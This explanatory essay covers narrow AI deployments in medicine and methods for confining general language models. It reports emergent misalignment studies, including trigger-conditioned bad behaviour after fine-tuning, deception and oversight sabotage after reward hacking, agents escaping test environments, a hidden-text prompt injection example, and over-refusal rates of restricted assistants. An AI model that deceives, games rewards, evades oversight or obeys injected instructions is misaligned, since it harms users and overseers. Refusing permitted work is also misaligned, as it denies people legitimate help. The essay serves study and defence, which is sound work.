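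Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy on 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, at ten primary-care sites. The company froze the software before the trial, and the sites' existing staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Expert photographers also took more detailed images, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded. Some of the researchers were affiliated with IDx, but the centre's grades were the standard for judging the system's results.

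The system found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease, a sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) of 87.2% after a statistical adjustment. Its specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears) was 90.7%. It caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard.

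An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the reference images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and to the less experienced people taking the pictures. This is a good reason to test a system where people will use it. The narrow task made such a trial practical, and the disease was common enough for 900 patients to be a large enough sample. Nearly a quarter of them had it, partly because the researchers recruited some people at higher risk. Fatal car crashes are so rare that researchers could learn little about them from a trial of that size.

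The trial also shows that a narrow system can miss signs of diseases outside its scope. Eleven patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the system cleared six of them because it wasn't designed to detect glaucoma. An eye specialist might have noticed the enlargement, but many of these patients might not have seen a specialist.

The system couldn't get good enough pictures of 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. So giving no result is only safe if the clinic sends the patient to someone who can examine them.

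Even a change of camera can require a new study. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a later version of the system that uses a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina. The system's makers ran another study at eight practices in 2023, with FDA advice on the design.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that the original product is used to find patients who need a specialist, not to give a final diagnosis. Its maker accepts legal liability for its results by contract and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it.

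### Acne prescriptions in Utah

On 5 October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the startup Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. For the pilot, the state has waived its usual rule that only a licensed clinician can do this. The patient answers questions about their medical history and uploads photographs of their face. The system then scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

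Utah's acne-prescribing system has a very narrow domain. It can choose from only eight medicines, all applied to the skin, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot is for adults with mild to moderate acne and excludes people who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. The state has therefore limited both how many mistakes the system can make and how serious they can be.

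Doctors review prescriptions less closely as more patients are treated. For the first 100 patients, a doctor checks each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 400, the system sends prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of them once a month. Nolla must tell the state about any harmful reaction within 24 hours and report how often its system agrees with the doctors.

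Kalra and Paddock's formula also applies to patients. If none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm, the state can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%, or one in 167. That would be poor reassurance for a drug that could kill someone, but it is probably good enough for creams whose worst common effect is peeling skin. Staged review therefore suits this pilot partly because the harms are small.

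Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. It also says its system agreed with doctors in over 96% of cases in its own tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If doctors disagreed with the system 4% of the time in the second stage, they would disagree with about 16 of the 400 prescriptions after patients had received them, though two doctors can also disagree about acne without either being wrong.

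Critics have also raised concerns about standards and oversight. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, said that AI practising medicine on its own should meet the same high standards as people, and doubted that it could. Utah's medical licensing board had protested when the state, without consulting it first, let another company, Doctronic, renew prescriptions. The state kept that programme but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before starting, and a doctor the board chose oversees the reviews.

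The pilot is too new to show how well the system prescribes, and there is already pressure to widen it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the company is exploring birth control and that its chief medical adviser hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13. Success with acne creams would be little evidence that the system can safely prescribe birth control pills, which can cause blood clots in some women.

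### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis happens when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis from their records, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its task was about as narrow as the eye test's, but it did much worse.

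Researchers usually grade such a model by the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported results between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with a total of 922,754 cases and found 0.65. Results from individual outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

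The model's use of antibiotics as a predictor may be part of the explanation. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could score well partly by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. The other likely cause is that hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping. Epic had narrowed the task but not the range of hospitals that used the model, and three test sites can't represent hundreds of hospitals.

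Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had each tuned it first. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at all four. Tuning a model to one hospital narrows its domain, so this result fits the idea that narrower is better. But Epic also changed the type of model, so the study can't separate the two effects.

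The hospitals still needed very different alarm thresholds to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The University of Michigan needed a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Even with the right threshold at each site, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each real case. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

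### Misuse of a narrow model

In 2022, researchers at a company that uses AI to design medicines reported that their model could also propose toxic molecules. Within hours it generated thousands, including some known chemical weapons. A proposed molecule is still far from a weapon, because someone has to make it. But the model was highly specialised, and it generated these molecules without going outside its domain.

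An operating domain protects against conditions that the designers didn't prepare for, but a person may be able to misuse a model without leaving that domain. The harm from misuse depends on the subject the model covers. IDx-DR can only report that it has found retinopathy, hasn't found it, or needs better pictures, and a stranger probably couldn't do much harm with that. A model that helps chemists avoid poisons has to contain some knowledge of what makes a molecule poisonous, so its makers can't easily remove the dangerous knowledge without losing the useful knowledge.

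### Intended use

Medical device regulators limit a product to its domain through its "intended use", the counterpart of the AI Act's "intended purpose". The US FDA judges intended use mainly from the maker's labels, advertising and other statements. The maker needs evidence that the device is safe and effective for that use, and a major change to the intended use normally requires a new application.

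IDx-DR, for example, is authorised only for health care providers to detect more than mild retinopathy in adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. These limits closely match its trial, in which the youngest participant was 22 and nobody had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. To offer the test to teenagers, the company would need evidence about teenagers.

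American doctors may generally use an authorised device for another purpose if they think it is right for a patient (off-label use), but the company may not advertise it for that purpose. This freedom is valuable because doctors often have patients whom no trial covered. It also means that use of a device can gradually move outside the domain it was tested in without anyone breaking the rules or changing the software.

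This drift can happen without bad intent. A clinic might start to treat a clear result from the eye test as proof of healthy eyes and stop reminding patients to see an optometrist. A patient with early glaucoma could then go untreated for years, even though the test worked as its maker promised. The EU's AI Act tries to cover some changes of this kind. A company that changes an AI system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the original provider's legal duties.

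Software can enforce some of these limits by itself. IDx-DR rejects blurred pictures, and Nolla's system is supposed to refer severe acne to a doctor. But a photograph of an eye doesn't show whether the patient has already been diagnosed with retinopathy, so the clinic has to ask.

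## Can a general-purpose model be kept to a narrow job?

IDx-DR, the eye test, can only grade photographs of the retina, because its makers built it only for that task. Most new "narrow" products, like the airline's chatbot for flights, run on a general-purpose language model, so the companies behind them have to restrict them to their task afterwards. The benefits of a bounded domain, such as easier testing, last only while the product stays inside it.

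Developers mainly keep a general-purpose model to a narrow job by instructing or training it to refuse other requests, fine-tuning it on one task, leaving dangerous subjects out of its training data, or limiting what the surrounding software lets it do.

### Refusing everything else

The easiest method is a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's first message. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, told a small model to do only maths and programming tasks and to answer "I cannot answer that" to anything else. The model refused only about a third of the language tasks it should have turned down, such as summarising an article, and wrongly refused 16% of the permitted tasks.

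Training worked better. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of requests to answer and requests to refuse, it refused 99% of off-topic requests of the kinds it was trained to refuse, but only 52% of other off-topic requests. Training it on more varied refusals helped a lot. A separate classifier that used the model's internal activity to decide whether to let a request through also helped a lot, catching 93% of off-topic requests of unfamiliar kinds.

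*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of instructions alone. The researchers turned each of 26 models into 21 single-purpose assistants, such as a bank's help desk and a scheduler for medical appointments. Each system prompt described the job, listed what to refuse and included rules for resisting tricks. The off-topic requests were 3,351 exam questions. The researchers also had another model rewrite each question to look like part of the assistant's job, so an algebra problem might become a puzzle about appointment slots.

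| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

Companies have since replaced these models, and the newer ones probably do better. But even a 95% refusal rate is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If a model had an independent 95.2% chance of refusing each disguised question, a user would have about a 50% chance of getting an answer within 14 attempts.

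Answering one off-topic question can also make a model more likely to answer others. In a test with a human-resources assistant, Llama-3.3 at first refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions. After it had answered one disguised off-topic question, it refused only 53% of the plain ones.

Lei and colleagues added a reminder after each user message telling the model to go back to the system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions from 4% to 85% and barely affected its on-topic answers. But the same reminder cut Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance rate for on-topic questions from 74% to 37%.

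They argue that an assistant has "fundamentally lost control" if it answers a harmless question it was told not to answer. I think this is too strong, since a model could answer forbidden algebra questions and still refuse to help with fraud. But a company that has tested its assistant only on questions about flights has no evidence of how well it answers questions on other subjects.

### Fine-tuning on one task

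Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies use it to make a model better at one job, but the effects may not stay within that job.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an exception, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant always answered programming requests with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes this experiment and extends it.

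Two control experiments help to show what caused the broad effect. It didn't appear when the researchers trained models on secure answers to the same requests, so training on code wasn't enough to cause it. It also didn't appear when they kept the insecure answers but had users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original requests, so the difference lay in what the examples implied about the assistant. Betley and colleagues suggested that a teacher's request explains the bad code without implying bad intentions.

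GPT-4.1 models from the second control group did give misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when Dubiński and colleagues worded their questions like the classroom requests in the training data. GPT-4o models from that group hardly ever did, and the rate for the secure-code models stayed near zero.

They found the same pattern after training GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which every fish recipe, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, rather than a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

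This matters more for narrow products than for general ones because the cues that trigger the bad behaviour resemble the training data, and a narrow product's users will supply such cues regularly. A safety test with only general questions could miss the problem completely.

#### Why does it spread?

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several patterns that had become stronger, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, the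 model already represents villainous characters, and the bad examples make it act more like them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar patterns to web documents about villains and domination.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, prefer a simpler explanation, that training on some examples affects similar prompts most. They measured how close each test question was to the training data inside the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer questions, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, without changing their content cut misalignment by about half on average. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment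 in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice. This made the second model worse, though it should have helped if both models had adopted the same evil persona.

The disagreement affects how developers should check a model. If one persona causes the effect, they can watch for a single warning sign whatever the training data was. If closeness to the training data matters most, they have to test prompts that resemble that particular data. The fishing-trip result fits closeness well, though closeness doesn't explain why training on poisonous recipes should lead to other kinds of bad behaviour at all.

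The effect also varies a lot. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on 13 flawed datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the training subject. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the models' average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size made no clear difference. Ministral had also lost some general ability, which may explain part of its score, and the researchers suspect that their training method reached only part of the Qwen model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that minor features of the data, such as the length of the answers, can strongly change the results.

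Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, which a careful company wouldn't choose. Wang and colleagues also tested a more realistic flaw, rewarding a model for cheating on real coding tasks. The model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. They could repair a model trained on insecure code with about 200 good examples, as judged by their standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues gave such a model 10,000 good examples, but about 0.4% of its answers were still misaligned when they asked for replies in a code format.

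Fine-tuning on good data therefore seems fairly safe, but it doesn't make a model narrow. A model fine-tuned on contracts can usually still write poems.

### Leaving subjects out of the training data

A model can't reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

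Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The strictest version removed all of these, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

The researchers measured the effect with questions on biology that is related to weapons but isn't itself dangerous. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

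More impressively, the filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of retraining meant to put the knowledge back, using about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights (its parameters) are public, and earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's processing of a dangerous subject, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

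Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. The filtered models could use a passage containing the answer as the unfiltered one did, and an agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little in such cases. That is reassuring about facts that are easy to look up, but less so about a more capable model that could help someone combine and apply them.

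The experiment also doesn't show that filtering would work as well in a very large model, which might work out missing facts from related ones. And filtering suits only subjects that developers can pick out and do without, so it wouldn't suit toxicity in a drug-design model, which needs that knowledge.

### Limiting permissions

The remaining method leaves the model alone and restricts what it can do. Security engineers call the principle least privilege, meaning that a program should have only the access it needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents at five levels. For an airline's customer-service agent, these could work as follows:

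- **Tools:** the agent can look up bookings and issue refunds, but has no access to staff records.
- **Steps:** it can use the refund tool only when the current step calls for a refund.
- **Details:** it can refund only this customer's booking, up to $200.
- **Data:** the booking system doesn't send it passport numbers.
- **Delegation:** if it passes work to another agent, that agent gets no more access than its part of the work requires.

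These limits can hold even if the model misbehaves, as long as something other than the model enforces them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) proposes a design in which the model only suggests actions, and an ordinary program with fixed rules allows or denies each one. If the program is correct and every action has to pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action.

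They argue that training can't give the same guarantee. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to summarise some papers, and an attacker has used white text on a white background to hide an instruction in one of them, telling the agent to send the attacker private files. The model receives its real instructions and the attacker's text in a single stream, and has no way to tell them apart that an attacker couldn't fake. Training can make the model fall for such tricks less often, but a rule that blocks the agent from sending files to outsiders works even when the model is fooled.

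The guarantee covers only forbidden actions. Bhattarai and Vu say that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful email. The airline's agent could also refund the wrong passengers $200 at a time without breaking a rule.

The guarantee also holds only if the limits are set correctly, which is much harder for a general agent than for an ordinary app. A weather app needs the same few permissions every day, while a general agent may need the calendar for one task and the bank account for the next. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) notes that an agent typically has access to all its tools whether or not the task needs them. It adds that the methods for setting detailed rules rely on tools with well-defined functions, and don't suit some agents that operate a computer, phone or browser directly. A rule can allow or deny "issue refund", but it is harder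 to write a rule for clicks, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

Software can estimate which permissions each task needs, but a request may be ambiguous, and an attacker may word it to gain excess access. Agents don't make up for loose limits by being careful. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary over 30% of the time. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how access that seems harmless in each of several agents can become riskier in combination. If one of a company's agents can read customer files and pass notes to another that can send email, the two together can leak the files.

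Finally, the enforcing software can have holes. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments.

### What each method guarantees

Different methods protect against different people. A company's customer can only talk to the product, but someone with a copy of the model can retrain it and connect it to any tools.

| Method | What it restricts | Against a user who rewords a request | Against someone with a copy of the model |
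|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and refusal training | What the model will answer | Varies from very good to almost useless | Very weak, since they can delete the instructions and retrain the model |
| Fine-tuning on one task | Nothing by itself | None | None |
| Filtering the training data | What the model knows | Good, unless the user supplies the knowledge | Good against a lot of retraining, at least in small models |
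| Permissions | What the model can do | Very good for forbidden actions, none for permitted ones | None |

Permissions are the best choice when the worry is an agent's actions, including accidents and attempts to escape control. They don't stop a user from getting dangerous information through conversation alone. Filtering is better suited to that kind of misuse. Refusals are good enough for keeping most customers on topic, but a company shouldn't rely on them to prevent serious harm.

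### What does narrowing cost in quality?

Medicine is a useful test case because companies and researchers have built many specialised medical models and tools. The results depend on what each study compares.

Extra medical training usually improves a model. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found gains on most of its health datasets. The benefit may shrink as models get larger. In *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026), the medical version of a small Gemma model diagnosed patients better than the original in most specialties. The medical version of a larger Gemma model did better than the original in some specialties but had no advantage in kidney disease, neurology or radiology.

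Hospitals, however, can look beyond two versions of the same model and buy the best general model available, which often outperforms specialised ones. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 real cases from online medical communities and graded them against points taken from doctors' replies. The best general model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. The best specialised one, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, about the same as a general model that anyone can download. GPT-4 likewise outperformed the specialised BloombergGPT on financial tasks. Makers of specialised models usually start from a weaker model, and the next general model soon overtakes their improvements.

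Products that add medical sources and checks to a general model are harder to judge. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which three general models beat two specialised clinical tools. But in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), American doctors who didn't know which system had written each answer rated the specialised tool OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The doctors thought OpenEvidence's answers were more accurate and easier to verify.

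The source of the questions may explain part of the difference. The doctors in the second study judged questions that people had put to OpenEvidence. Recent research with the opposite result took its questions from a company's ChatGPT system, according to the study. People probably learn which questions a tool handles well and bring it more of those, so each test may have favoured the system that supplied the questions.

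Restricting a model has a different drawback from specialising it, because a restricted product turns away some legitimate requests. Gemma's response to the reminder was an extreme case. Permission limits can also block legitimate actions, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring how often a system wrongly denies an action as well as how many attacks it stops. Otherwise a developer could get a perfect security score by blocking everything.

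### Can domain knowledge be separated from general understanding?

A narrow job probably needs more than narrow knowledge, so developers probably can't avoid most of these problems by training a model on that subject alone. Yan and colleagues found that the most common error in their medical cases, 35% to 48% of the total, was failing to fit medical knowledge to the particular patient rather than lacking a fact.

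A lorry driver with diabetes who works nights might ask when to take insulin. A good answer depends on when night workers eat and sleep, and on how dangerous it is to faint at the wheel. A medical textbook covers insulin but little of the rest. As in Bar-Hillel's playpen example, a narrow task can require general knowledge.

The evidence is mixed. Yan and colleagues also found that giving models relevant medical documents recovered much of the performance they had lost on newer cases, so specialist facts matter too. O'Brien and colleagues removed one body of specialist knowledge without noticeable harm to the rest.

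These findings are compatible, because removing one subject from a general model is much easier than removing everything except one subject. Few everyday conversations depend on the details of virology, so an airline could use a model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses. But almost every conversation about virology or flights depends on ordinary language and knowledge of everyday life. An airline would struggle with a model that knew only about flights, because a passenger might write that her father is dying and she has to reach Lagos before the weekend.

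## Does requiring a person to assist or approve make a system safer?

An airline can't easily get a model that knows only about flights, but it can have an employee approve each refund before the chatbot issues it. This uses Rich and Waters's assistant approach as a safeguard. In 1992, developers kept an expert in charge because the software couldn't finish the job alone, but a company today might do so even if the software could finish it.

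A person tends to make a system safer when they have relevant information that the system lacks and time to use it. Approval helps much less when the system is better at the job than the person checking it. These reviewers often miss the system's rare errors and sometimes make good work worse.

### What a person can add

Having a person check a system's output should stop many errors. If the system gets one case in 100 wrong and the reviewer catches four-fifths of those errors, one case in 500 will still be wrong. Review works best when the person and the system make different kinds of mistake. For example, a tired accountant might swap two digits, which software rarely does, while software might count a cancelled invoice as unpaid, which the accountant would notice.

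People also supply context that nobody has written down. In the spreadsheet test where a model missed three tenancies, a daily user of the workbook would probably have known about the extra sheet. During the Bun port, Sumner stepped in when the agents began writing long excuses for awkward code.

Finally, a person can be held responsible. A doctor who signs a prescription can lose their licence over it, so they have a reason to be careful, and the patient knows whom to complain to. But someone can be responsible without a person reviewing each result. The maker of IDx-DR, the eye test, accepts liability for results that no specialist has checked.

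These benefits mostly concern accidents. Approval by the user does nothing against misuse, because a fraudster will happily approve each step of the fraud.

### When a reviewer does more harm than good

The figure of one in 500 leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 1% of them wrong. The reviewer catches 80 of the 100 errors but also wrongly overrides 1% of the 9,900 correct outputs, which is 99 cases. That leaves 119 wrong results, compared with 100 without the reviewer.

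The result depends heavily on how good the system is. This table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the system's error rate:

| System's error rate | Wrong without review | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Wrong with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,600 | 80 | 480 |
| 5% | 500 | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| 1% | 100 | 80 | 99 | 119 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8 | 100 | 102 |

The reviewer who prevents three-quarters of the mistakes of a poor system makes an excellent one about ten times worse. In general, review is worthwhile if:

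```
e × c × M  >  (1 − e) × f × W
```

Here *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *f* is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overrides. *M* is the harm from a missed error, and *W* is the harm from a wrong override. If *M* and *W* are equal, this reviewer prevents as much harm as they cause when the error rate is about 1.2%.

Missing a system's error often does far more harm than wrongly overriding it. Wrongly blocking a coding agent's command may waste a minute, while letting the agent delete a live database may destroy a company's records. If the system's error rate is 1%, review is worthwhile when a missed error does at least 1.24 times as much harm as a wrong override. If the error rate is 0.1%, a missed error has to do about 12.5 times as much harm. Review can therefore still make sense for a very good system, but only where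 missing an error is much worse than wrongly overriding the system.

The table probably overestimates how many errors reviewers catch, because it keeps their catch rate at 80% however rare errors become.

### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is unlikely in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators had once controlled the process by hand and now watched a computer do it. Designers often saw operators as unreliable and wanted to remove them, but left them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which were often the hardest.

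An experienced operator can change a process in a few smooth steps, but this skill fades without practice, so someone who has monitored an automated plant for years may handle it like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would never have learned it that way.

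Operators also need to know what is happening in the process when they take over. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't get that preparation.

Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

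The most serious irony Bainbridge describes is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can't follow its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge called this checking an "impossible task".

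That claim seems too strong for tasks where checking the work is easier than doing it. For example, anyone can see that a robot vacuum cleaner has missed a corner. The claim fits much better when good and bad results look alike, as with the silent failures in Uddin's construction safety programs.

### Drivers who are supposed to be watching

Driver assistance brought Bainbridge's problem to public roads. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but it is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road all the time.

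NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use (*ODI Resume*, 2024). It set aside about half, for example because the other vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Fourteen people died in these frontal crashes.

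NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could work this out. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for more than ten seconds in 19. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents with records of how drivers responded, the driver either didn't brake or braked less than a second before the crash. These drivers had met Tesla's own requirements for showing that they were paying attention.

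NHTSA blamed the design as well as the drivers. It called Tesla an industry outlier for pairing a system that did a great deal by itself with weak checks on the driver. Autopilot's automatic steering switched off when a driver adjusted the steering, while rival systems paused and then resumed, so Tesla's drivers had a reason not to steer. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged people to trust the system too much.

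The Autopilot investigation shows that a legal duty to watch the road, with a brake pedal always within reach, often wasn't enough to prevent a crash. The crash reports don't show how often supervision works, because nobody records the crashes that attentive drivers prevented. NHTSA also says that gaps in Tesla's data make the true crash rate uncertain. The investigation therefore doesn't prove that driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it.

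In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA then opened a new inquiry into whether the stronger warnings had worked. The agency is also investigating Tesla's more advanced system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). According to the Associated Press's *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), it is examining nine crashes in which the software didn't quickly alert drivers to take over when fog or other poor conditions obscured the cameras' view. That inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles. Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes.

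Robotaxis avoid the problem of the inattentive driver by not having one, but then the car has to handle every emergency itself.

### Doctors and wrong advice

Review can fail even when people look carefully at a case, because they may accept a machine's wrong answer. This is known as automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each radiologist read 50 mammograms, along with suggested scores for how suspicious the images looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

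| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The earlier calculation's assumption that a reviewer catches 80% of errors looks optimistic by comparison. However, the radiologists were reading images for an experiment, and no patient depended on their answers.

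People can also gain little from the advice of a system that performs better than they do. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that randomly assigned 50 physicians from family, internal and emergency medicine to diagnose up to six written cases, either with the usual reference sources alone or with a language model as well. The median score was 76% for physicians with the model and 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

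Doctors don't always defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the comparison doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been badly wrong.

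### How people and AI do together on average

Because single experiments can mislead, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations so that they could compare accuracy in one experiment with quality in another.

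People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone.

When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54.

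Two tasks from one of these experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's help with it. People who could barely tell fake reviews from real ones had no good way to decide when to overrule the AI.

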